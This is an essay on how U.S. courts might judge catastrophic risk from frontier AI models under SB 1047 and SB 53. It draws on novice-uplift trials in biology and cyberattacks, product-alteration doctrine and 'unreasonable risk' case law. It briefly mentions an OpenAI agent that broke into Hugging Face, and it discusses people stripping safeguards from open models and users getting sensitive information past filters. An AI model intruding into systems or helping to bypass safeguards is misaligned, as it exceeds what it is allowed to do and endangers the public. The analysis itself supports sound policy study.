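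The policy arguments also conflict. A wide reading of "usable" could make a developer answerable for clear teaching, although the author of an equally clear textbook would face no such law. A textbook, however, does not answer a reader's follow-up questions or examine his mistakes. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, sees a stark difference between getting a synthesised answer and trying, probably without success, to find the pieces oneself, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

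SB 53's test of whether the information is public "in a substantially similar form" does not mention an ordinary person. A standard recipe for growing cells probably has many equivalents online. If a user uploads a photograph of his own dying cells and asks what went wrong, the diagnosis of his experiment is not public, though the general advice may be.

The laws also differ on which other AI systems count as alternative sources of information. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller, uncovered chatbot that gave the same answer. The exclusion would have applied to more information as small models improved. SB 53 rules out every foundation model, meaning any broadly trained, general-purpose model, whatever its size, so a developer cannot use the exclusion merely because another company's chatbot gives the same information.

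### Testing whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

After an attack, investigators could read the attacker's conversations with the chatbot, if the developer had kept them. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that harms could be traced to their models. But to stop a release before anyone attacks, the state needs evidence of uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm compared with what they could do by other means. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results.

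*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers turned off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

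For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 people without AI (6.6 percent).

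A developer defending its model would cite that result first. It would add that commercial chatbots have filters, that a real attacker must find his own laboratory and materials, and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. It could also challenge the state's expert witnesses by pointing out that specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed and 12 percent of the other group.

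The plaintiff would answer that nine successes are too few to show much. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

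The plaintiff would also point out that the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it could still have value as evidence in court. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a securities case about side effects of a cold remedy, the Supreme Court held that evidence can be material even if it isn't statistically significant.

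After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a somewhat lower success rate with AI and one more than twice as high.

### From an average effect to legal proof

Courts already have a test for when such ratios prove causation. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law considered whether a pregnancy drug had caused birth defects. The court required plaintiffs who relied on population statistics alone to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, because only then was it more likely than not that the drug had caused a particular child's injury.

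By the trial's central estimate, for every 100 people who would succeed at a task without AI, 142 would succeed with it. AI would account for 42 of those 142 successes, or about 30 percent. At the top of the interval, a ratio of 2.62, the share would be 62 percent. It would therefore be more likely than not that AI caused a given person's success under the highest plausible estimate, but not under the central one. Evidence about the individual, such as conversation logs, could change the answer.

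Under a ban on creating risk, the state can instead argue that a release made successful attacks more likely, without identifying which future attack would depend on AI. If the release made such attacks 42 percent more common, and each one could kill thousands of people, the increase might be unreasonable even though most of the successful attackers would not have needed the model.

An attack involves more than a laboratory task, and small effects at each stage can compound. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that every stage must succeed, so someone with a 50 percent chance at each of seven stages has about a 0.8 percent chance overall. If AI raised the chance to 70 percent at every stage, the overall chance would be about 8 percent, roughly ten times as high. If it helped that much at only one stage, the overall chance would be about 1.1 percent.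 Olvera believes that AI helps substantially with obtaining materials but much less with the physical work that follows.

The trial's comparison group also raises a legal problem. Its members had no AI at all. That fits SB 53's exclusion fairly well, because the law doesn't count other foundation models as public sources. Under SB 1047, a developer could have objected that the comparison group should have had access to smaller, uncovered models. Two competent experiments could give different estimates of uplift just because their comparison groups had access to different resources.

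### What the trial leaves open about newer models

Righetti, a co-author, calls the result a "mid-2025 snapshot" in an essay for the research organization METR (2026). Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because models improve and users get better at working with them.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzed the DNA assembly task using conversation transcripts and laboratory notebooks, and suggests that the models' mistakes held participants back more than the original results implied. In the original count, 56 members of the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so the participants' lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41 percent)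 succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. This weakens a developer's claim that users' inexperience in the laboratory will protect the public. But the finding does not show how many novices would succeed with the newer models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of late-2026 systems.

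Models from 2025 already gave novices a large benefit on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that users weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study involved fewer than 60 people and no laboratory work, so it is better evidence of expert-level assistance than of a material contribution to an attack.

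A trial on cyberattacks also found little clear effect. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to complete three simulated attacks and gave half of the participants access to AI. Most differences in completion between the two groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Half of the AI users had requests refused, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards. The newest model in the trial was GPT-5, from August 2025.

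Trials like these measure how much an AI system helps a human. They are much less informative about a system that acts by itself, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. In such a case, the state could argue that the model "caused" the harm, without having to consider what a human attacker would have managed without it.

Even with a clear finding of uplift, a court would have to estimate how much that uplift increased the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but a court ruling before any attack may have no firmer evidence.

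### Copies that other people change

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, one stranger may alter the model, another may build it into an app, and a third may use the app to plan an attack.

Product law gives the developer a possible defense. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial alteration after the sale, although there was evidence that it knew what the factory was doing. A developer could argue that removing a model's safeguards is a similar alteration. California courts are more willing to hold a manufacturer liable when an alteration was foreseeable, and developers know that people remove safeguards from open models.

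SB 1047 would have limited this defense. It would have made a developer responsible for exact copies of its model, some fine-tuned copies, copies changed in other ways, and copies combined with other software. The developer's tests would also have had to address the possibility that the model could help someone build another dangerous model.

An exception covered harm involving a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do harm. For example, if a hacking program found and attacked its targets by itself and used the model only to write summaries, the model's developer would not have been responsible. The exception would not have applied if the model chose the targets and wrote the attack code.

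Responsibility would mostly have moved to a second company once it spent enough on fine-tuning to become a developer itself. The original developer might still have faced a claim that its model had materially enabled the harm, since the new model could not have existed without it. Taken literally, that argument would make the original developer answerable for every model derived from its own. A court could instead ask where the dangerous ability came from. The original developer would have a weak defense if its model could already guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the second company would be the more natural defendant if it had added that ability by training the model on specialized virology data.

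SB 53 has no separate category for altered copies. It defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights counts as deployment. The developer must therefore consider foreseeable changes when it assesses catastrophic risk. An altered copy presumably remains a frontier model, because the compute used in its original training still counts. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers might not qualify, even if it learned the same dangerous skills.

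A model can also become dangerous long after release. Suppose a developer tests an open model thoroughly and finds no serious risk, but two years later somebody invents software that lets it design weapons. A court would probably judge the original release by what the developer could have foreseen at the time. Under the ARCH Act, by contrast, the developer would be strictly liable for released weights, however carefully it had tested them. If the developer still offered the files for download, it would still be making the model available, and SB 1047's ban could have applied to each new day of distribution. A court could have ordered the developer to take the files down, but not to retrieve the copies other people already had.

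## What has "unreasonable risk" meant in other safety laws?

Under SB 1047 or the first version of New York's RAISE Act, a state that proved an AI model made mass-casualty attacks more likely would also have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Neither text defined "unreasonable," so a judge would probably have looked at older safety laws. Congress has used the phrase "unreasonable risk" since the 1960s in laws regulating cars, chemicals and household products. Federal decisions on those laws would not bind a state judge interpreting a state AI law, but they contain most of the available reasoning about the phrase.

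### Weighing danger against cost

In 1976 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, issued a safety standard for swimming pool slides. The law allowed the commission to impose only requirements "reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury". Adults who slid headfirst could hit the bottom of the pool and be paralysed. The commission found no more than 11 such cases in six years, with over 350,000 slides in use. By an industry estimate the risk was about one in 10 million, lower than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning.

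Aqua Slide 'N' Dive, which had made 95 percent of the slides, challenged the standard. In 1978 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied a balancing test that another court had borrowed from negligence law. Under this test, an agency may regulate if the severity of the injury, multiplied by its likelihood, outweighs the harm that the regulation does to manufacturers and consumers, including higher prices and less useful products. A Senate report had given the example of a sharp knife. The risk is reasonable because a blunt knife would be useless, but it might be unreasonable if the knife were part of a child's cutlery set.

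The judges did not dismiss a risk of one in 10 million as too remote. They reasoned that paralysis is so terrible that almost any measure that really promised to prevent it would seem justified. The commission lost because it could not show that its measures would work. It had required warning signs without testing them. It had also required a chain across the ladder to keep children off slides in deep water, but the only test of the chain took place in a consultant's back yard, with his neighbors' children.

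Judge John Minor Wisdom agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had asked for too much proof about the signs. He wrote that a safety measure has to reduce a risk but need not eliminate it. In his view, the commission's real failure was that it had no reliable evidence of how many buyers the signs would scare away.

A state trying to block an AI model could cite this decision to argue that even a very small chance of catastrophe may be unreasonable. But it would have to show that blocking the model would reduce the danger, which is difficult if attackers can use a rival's model instead. The judges also thought that consumers who understand and accept a risk may be acting reasonably, but that argument is much weaker when a product endangers people who never chose to use it.

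Federal vehicle law defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents". The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) concerned wheels that broke on pickup trucks. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels. A statistician projected that the government could have documented 1,503 by contacting every owner known to have reported a failure, or about one in 540 of the 810,000 wheels sold.

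Nobody disputed that a broken wheel was dangerous, so the judges did not have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. General Motors blamed owners for overloading their trucks, though one of its own lawyers had said everybody knows that trucks are sometimes overloaded. The judges found that Congress used the word "unreasonable" to call for a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost. A carmaker therefore did not have to build a wheel that could survive four times its specified load, but it did have to allow for ordinary misuse.

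Once the government proved a significant number of failures that age and wear did not explain, General Motors had to prove that gross and unforeseeable abuse had caused them. The judges sent the case back for a trial on that point. An AI developer whose terms of use forbid weapons research would be in a similar position. Developers know that some users break these terms, so a judge might well treat a violation as ordinary misuse.

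In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government alleged that brakes locked too early and relied on circumstantial evidence of failure. The D.C. Circuit called this a "starkly different situation" from an earlier case, in which the government could point to hundreds of broken wheels, and General Motors won. The evidence against an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone would usually be circumstantial too.

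### How much evidence a ban needs

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam, a wall insulation for houses that released formaldehyde gas. To ban a product, the commission had to find that it posed an unreasonable risk of injury and that no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public.

The commission had air measurements from 1,164 insulated homes. Formaldehyde averaged 0.08 parts per million over the nine years after installation, compared with 0.03 in homes without the foam. The commission also had an experiment in which 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 parts per million and 103 developed nasal cancer. It used a computer model to combine the two datasets and estimated that living in an insulated home for nine years added a cancer risk of zero to 51 in a million.

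In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down the Commission's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. Of the homes tested, 827 belonged to people who had complained about the foam, so the measurements may have overstated the formaldehyde level in an average home. The court also thought a single experiment on 240 rats was too small to give a precise estimate of cancer risk, and that 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed the result drastically.

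The point about sample size is weak. With 103 cancers among 240 rats, chance would typically change the count by about eight, and a change of 20 would be rare. The commission's bigger problem was that these rats breathed nearly 180 times as much formaldehyde as the average resident. Rats in the same experiment that breathed 5.6 or 2.0 parts per million did not develop a statistically significant number of cancers.

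The industry relied on eleven studies of about 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. The judges agreed with the commission that these studies did not prove the foam safe. A risk of 51 in a million would mean only about half a case of cancer among 10,000 people.

The commission had also found that the foam irritated people's eyes, throats and lungs, and some families had left their homes. The judges accepted that the complaints showed "a real problem". But they held that an agency must predict how likely an injury is, at least in general terms, before it can call the risk unreasonable.

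The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The solicitor general, who decides which cases the government appeals, told the commission that he was not disputing the merits of the ban, according to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans, but this does not establish how much risk the foam had posed.

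Some AI evidence has the same weaknesses. Developers hire experts to try to make a model misbehave. Like the data from homes with complaints, these tests can reveal a danger without showing how often it would arise in normal use. In the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices, the range of estimated effects included no benefit, just as the foam estimate included zero. But if judges required a representative sample of catastrophes, governments could not act until catastrophes had happened.

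### Proving that nothing milder would work

Asbestos causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. In 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than 100 studies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most products that contained it. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to act if a chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". But the agency had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection.

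The EPA expected its asbestos ban to save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future, at a cost of about $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit set aside most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The agency had compared a total ban with no new regulation. The judges said it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and moved to stricter ones in turn, estimating the costs and benefits of each. They observed that banning almost any product would make the world a little safer, so added safety alone could not justify a ban.

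The EPA had also declined to evaluate the dangers of substitutes. Credible evidence indicated that putting non-asbestos brakes in cars designed for asbestos ones might cause more road deaths. Plastic pipe, the most likely replacement for asbestos pipe, is made with a chemical that causes cancer. The agency had to respond when companies brought it credible evidence of such dangers, though it did not have to look for every one itself.

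Finally, the judges compared the cost of the ban with the number of lives it would save, one product at a time.

| Banned product | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | About 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
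| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

The asbestos ban as a whole cost only about $2 million to $5 million per life saved, because banning asbestos brakes saved many lives fairly cheaply. It could therefore look reasonable overall even though parts of it looked wasteful. A judge would similarly have to choose whether to assess a general-purpose AI model as a whole or use by use, since its benefits come from thousands of uses and its catastrophic risk may come from only a few.

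The judges also insisted that the EPA discount lives saved in the future, as it discounted costs. At 3 percent a year, one of the rates the EPA used, a life saved in 50 years counts as less than a quarter of a life saved today. Discounting would greatly reduce the weight of a distant catastrophe and give almost no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent from living.

Rothschild (2024) recounts that people long considered the Toxic Substances Control Act ineffective after the EPA failed to ban asbestos. If an AI law contained the same "least burdensome" clause, a regulator that wanted to stop a release would first have to show that filters, customer checks and a limited release would not be enough. New models might well appear faster than the regulator could finish that analysis.

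### Leaving cost out of the finding

Judges usually assume that a law against unreasonable risk calls for some weighing of costs. The Supreme Court said so in a footnote to *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, and the Fifth Circuit quoted that footnote in the asbestos case. A legislature that wants judges to ignore cost should therefore say so in the statute.

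Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough that it no longer presents that risk. Congress also deleted the requirement that the agency choose the "least burdensome" restrictions.

Cost still matters at the second stage, when the EPA chooses among restrictions. The agency must consider their economic effects as far as practicable, and it can temporarily exempt a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative. But it no longer has to show that a ban is worth the cost before it can call a chemical's risk unreasonable.

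Removing cost as a factor has not ended the disagreements. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos used in the United States. *Asbestos Tug of War* (Goldhaber, 2025) reports that the agency announced a review of the ban the following year. The article was written for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that had supported overturning the foam ban in 1983. In July 2025 the EPA told the court hearing challenges to the asbestos ban that it had dropped its plan to reconsider it.

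In January 2025 the EPA found that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk. That December, under a new administration, it proposed a different calculation that would treat higher exposures as safe. Both administrations applied the same statute, and neither could consider cost, but they disagreed about how to read the science.

In September 2025 the agency also proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately, instead of making one finding for the whole chemical, and to give more weight to workers' protective equipment. Under an AI statute, a regulator could likewise judge a model as a whole or one use at a time, and it could assume that safeguards will work or consider what happens if someone removes them.

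Nuclear law requires a minimum level of safety regardless of cost, but considers cost when requiring further improvements. The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection to the health or safety of the public". In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that it could order safety improvements at existing plants only if they would substantially increase protection and the increase would justify the cost.

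The D.C. Circuit struck down that rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) because it could have let the commission consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The judges held that the commission must ensure adequate protection regardless of cost, but may weigh the added benefit against the cost when it requires more safety than that. Adequate protection did not mean zero risk, so the commission still had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

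A drafter could use the same structure for AI, though the hard part would be setting the maximum level of catastrophic risk. No developer could release a model above that level, however valuable the model was. Below it, the developer would have to add only safeguards worth their cost.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

The Supreme Court discussed numerical levels of risk in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene, an industrial chemical, can cause leukemia. Federal law defined a workplace safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

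The agency assumed that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe, so it set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. It did not estimate how many workers would get leukemia at 10 parts per million. The Supreme Court set the new limit aside. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, and that before tightening a limit the agency had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had given the agency too little guidance.

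Stevens gave two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapors that contained benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He did not say where in the millionfold gap between these figures a risk becomes significant, and said he was not imposing a "mathematical straitjacket". The agency could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

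The illustrations use different units, which matters because small risks add up. If 330 million Americans each drank five glasses of that water a day, about 600 of them would eventually die from each year's drinking. An AI model that answered a billion questions a day, with a one-in-a-billion chance per answer of enabling an attack, would enable about one attack a day. A numerical limit in an AI law would have to specify whether it applied to each answer, each model or each year.

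The agency did that calculation in 1987. It estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 per 1,000 at 1 part per million, and it adopted the lower limit again. The remaining risk was still ten times Stevens's example of a significant risk, but the agency went no lower because a stricter limit was not feasible.

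When evaluating chemicals, the EPA has since generally used lifetime cancer risk benchmarks of one in 10,000 for workers and one in a million for the general public, without treating either as a strict limit.

In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals under which reactor accidents should raise a nearby resident's risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%, and the local population's risk of fatal cancer by no more than 0.1%. An American's yearly risk of accidental death was about five in 10,000, so the first goal limits the added risk to about one in 2 million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one such accident per century on average.

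These goals are policy, and a plant that misses one does not automatically lose its licence. In a second *Union of Concerned Scientists* case in 1989, the D.C. Circuit let the commission keep judging adequate protection case by case, without a numerical definition.

Engineers can compare a reactor with such numbers because they can break an accident into steps. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and its operators then fail to restore power soon enough one time in 10. The yearly chance of this accident is 1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or two in a million. Engineers estimate each figure from tests and operating records, then add up the chances of many possible accidents. They can still miss a sequence of failures or wrongly assume that two failures are independent. AI developers do not have comparable failure rates for most of the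 steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

The nuclear goals would also need adapting because they limit the risk to each person. If 1,000 people live near a plant, a risk of one in 2 million a year means an average of one death every 2,000 years. If an AI system exposed all eight billion people on Earth to the same yearly risk, the average would be 4,000 deaths a year. If one event could kill everybody, the same limit would permit a one-in-2-million chance of extinction every year.

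### One release under three readings

The older laws therefore support three readings of "unreasonable risk" or similar terms. A judge can weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, consider the risk alone, or require a numerical level of safety.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose an AI model produces $1 billion in benefits a year and has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of materially enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. That averages 0.1 deaths a year. If society values preventing a death at $13 million, close to the figure federal agencies use, the expected harm is $1.3 million a year.

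| Reading | What the judge asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance risk against cost | Does the expected harm exceed the loss from stopping the release? | Lawful, since $1.3 million is far below $1 billion |
| Judge risk alone | Is this chance of 10,000 deaths acceptable, whatever the benefits? | Uncertain |
| Require a numerical level | Is the yearly chance below the limit? | Lawful if the limit is one in 10,000, unlawful if it is one in a million |

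Balancing costs against risk could still require a safeguard. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $650,000 of expected harm a year, so it would be worth buying at $500,000 a year but not at $1 million.

If the attack would instead kill all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives a year, or about $1 trillion, and balancing would forbid the release. A limit on the probability alone would give the same answer as before, because it does not depend on the number of deaths. A drafter who chose that reading would need a lower limit for larger disasters.

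Balancing is also very sensitive to errors in the estimated probability. If the true chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected loss would be about $100 million a year and the release would be lawful again. Experts' estimates may well differ by more than that. A judgment about risk alone avoids putting a price on lives, but it is the least predictable of the three.

### How courts review an agency's finding

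In the slide, foam and asbestos cases, the judges reviewed an agency's decision. Most federal rules must pass the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which requires the agency to consider the relevant factors and explain its choice rationally. Congress set a stricter test in the consumer product and chemical laws, which require "substantial evidence". This means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate after looking at the whole record, including evidence against the agency's decision.

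The substantial evidence standard is less demanding than it sounds, because an agency can meet it even if the record would also support the opposite conclusion. In the slide case, however, the Fifth Circuit explained that Congress wanted judges to review the commission's work more closely than usual, but gave them informal records that are hard to examine. The record in that case ran to nearly 2,000 pages and had no index.

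Judges have also faulted agencies for disclosing evidence too late. In the slide case, the commission published its economic study after the public could no longer comment. In the asbestos case, the EPA waited until its hearings were over to reveal a method of estimating exposure that raised the ban's expected benefits by more than a third. An AI regulator that relied on secret test results could face the same objection, because outsiders could not check them.

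The Supreme Court deferred more to regulators in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), two months after the foam decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear waste, once permanently buried, would have no significant effect on the environment. The court upheld the assumption without dissent, because the commission had disclosed that it was uncertain and was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". The court said judges should generally be at their most deferential on such questions.

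That principle would help a federal AI regulator whose predictions about a model rested on incomplete tests. It would help equally if the regulator had wrongly predicted that the model was safe, since *Baltimore Gas*, the waste case, also involved a prediction of safety. But the court in that case applied the looser test for ordinary federal rules, so a developer would argue that the decision counts for less under a statute that requires substantial evidence.

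Until 2024, federal judges also deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

A federal judge would therefore decide independently whether "unreasonable risk" in an AI statute allowed the regulator to consider cost, but would normally defer to the regulator's prediction of how likely the model was to help an attacker. It is less clear how much the judge would defer on whether a particular level of risk is unreasonable. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and that words such as "reasonable" can be a sign of it. A regulator would cite that passage, and a developer would reply that the judge still decides the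 limits of the discretion. Congress could avoid much of this argument by expressly authorising the agency to define "unreasonable risk".

This deference would not have been available under SB 1047, which left the decision to a court after the attorney general sued. The truck wheel case is a closer model. The D.C. Circuit explained that the trial court had to hear the evidence afresh and that the government had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, even though its own engineers had already found the wheels defective. In a similar AI case, the judge or jury would have to make the scientific prediction themselves.

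## How would a court decide whether a frontier model's risk is unreasonable?

A judge with no regulator's finding to review would probably start with negligence law, where American courts have the most practice in telling reasonable risks from unreasonable ones. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* is little help, because it describes an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

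The Restatement (Third) of Torts, reproduced in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, lists three main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of eliminating or reducing the risk.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man who should have been minding it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). The owner was negligent if

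B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and how much it reduces the expected loss.

To apply the formula to deaths, a court needs a dollar value for preventing one. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) puts it at $14.2 million in 2025. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.

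Suppose that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of materially enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that a safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths would fall from ten a year to one. At $14.2 million per death, preventing nine deaths is worth about $128 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If both probabilities were half as high, the safeguard would prevent about $64 million in expected harm a year, and leaving it out would still be negligent.

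If the model could kill all 8.2 billion people on Earth, the loss at $14.2 million per person would be about $116 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual economic output. The table shows whether the formula requires a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and removes the danger entirely.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected loss per year | $1 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|
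| 1 in 1 million | $116 billion | Required |
| 1 in 100 million | $1.16 billion | Barely required |
| 1 in 1 billion | $116 million | Not required |

An expert witness could defend the first of these probabilities or the last, and the verdict would depend on which one the court believed.

Hand did not expect people to calculate with his formula. He put no figures into it in *Carroll Towing*, and two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he wrote that the burden of precautions was the only one of the three quantities anybody could ever estimate, and often not even that.

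### Pricing the end of the world

Richard Posner, the appeals judge who wrote the *Indiana Harbor Belt* decision about the leaking rail car, put figures on a catastrophic risk in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Some people feared that a particle accelerator on Long Island might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole planet into matter like itself. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a one in 10 million chance of it for each year that the machine ran.

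Posner estimated that over ten years the accelerator would produce $2.1 billion in benefits and cost $1.7 billion. The discounted expected loss from extinction was another $500 million, for a net loss of $100 million. He concluded that the accelerator might not be worth running.

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) reran the calculation with slightly different inputs. Posner had admitted that his figure of $250 million for the yearly benefit was arbitrary, so Johnson used $350 million. He also valued a life at $35,000 instead of Posner's $50,000. These changes gave the project a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

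Posner put a very low value on a life because he thought people demand almost no compensation for tiny risks. Workers' wages implied about $5 million per life at ordinary levels of danger, but he guessed that the figure would fall to $50,000 for a danger as remote as a strangelet disaster. Johnson objects that a death is equally bad whether its cause was likely or unlikely. If people undervalue small risks, he argues, a court that adopts their valuations makes their mistake part of the law.

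The table uses Johnson's alternatives, with Posner's yearly probability and no discounting.

| How to value extinction | Loss | Expected loss per year at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 a life for six billion people, doubled to allow for future generations | $600 trillion | $60 million |
| $5 million a life, living people only | $30 quadrillion | $3 billion |
| $129,000 per year of life, for six billion people until the sun destroys the Earth | $3.87 septillion | $387 quadrillion |
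| The common law's usual damages for an instant death with no surviving family | Nothing | Nothing |

A court could also treat the loss as infinite, but then it would have to forbid the project if the probability of that loss were anything above zero, even one in a trillion. Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is little help in such a case.

That is a little too harsh on Posner. He chose a low value for a life to favor the accelerator, and the $5 million figure makes his conclusion much stronger. The probability is the weaker input because it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

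Posner also proposed what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, which starts with what people spend to prevent a catastrophe and calculates the probability that would justify the spending. A developer that refuses to pay $1 billion a year to eliminate the risk of a $116 quadrillion loss is acting as if the yearly chance were below one in 116 million. A court would then need to decide only whether the true chance was above or below that number, and the developer's executives could have to explain under oath why they thought it was below. The method would not settle the question if credible estimates fell on both sides of that number.

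### Worst cases and releases that nobody can undo

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who used to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has proposed special rules for such cases. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues for precautions against the worst outcomes on three grounds. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And risk, where the odds are known, differs from uncertainty, where nobody can assign odds.

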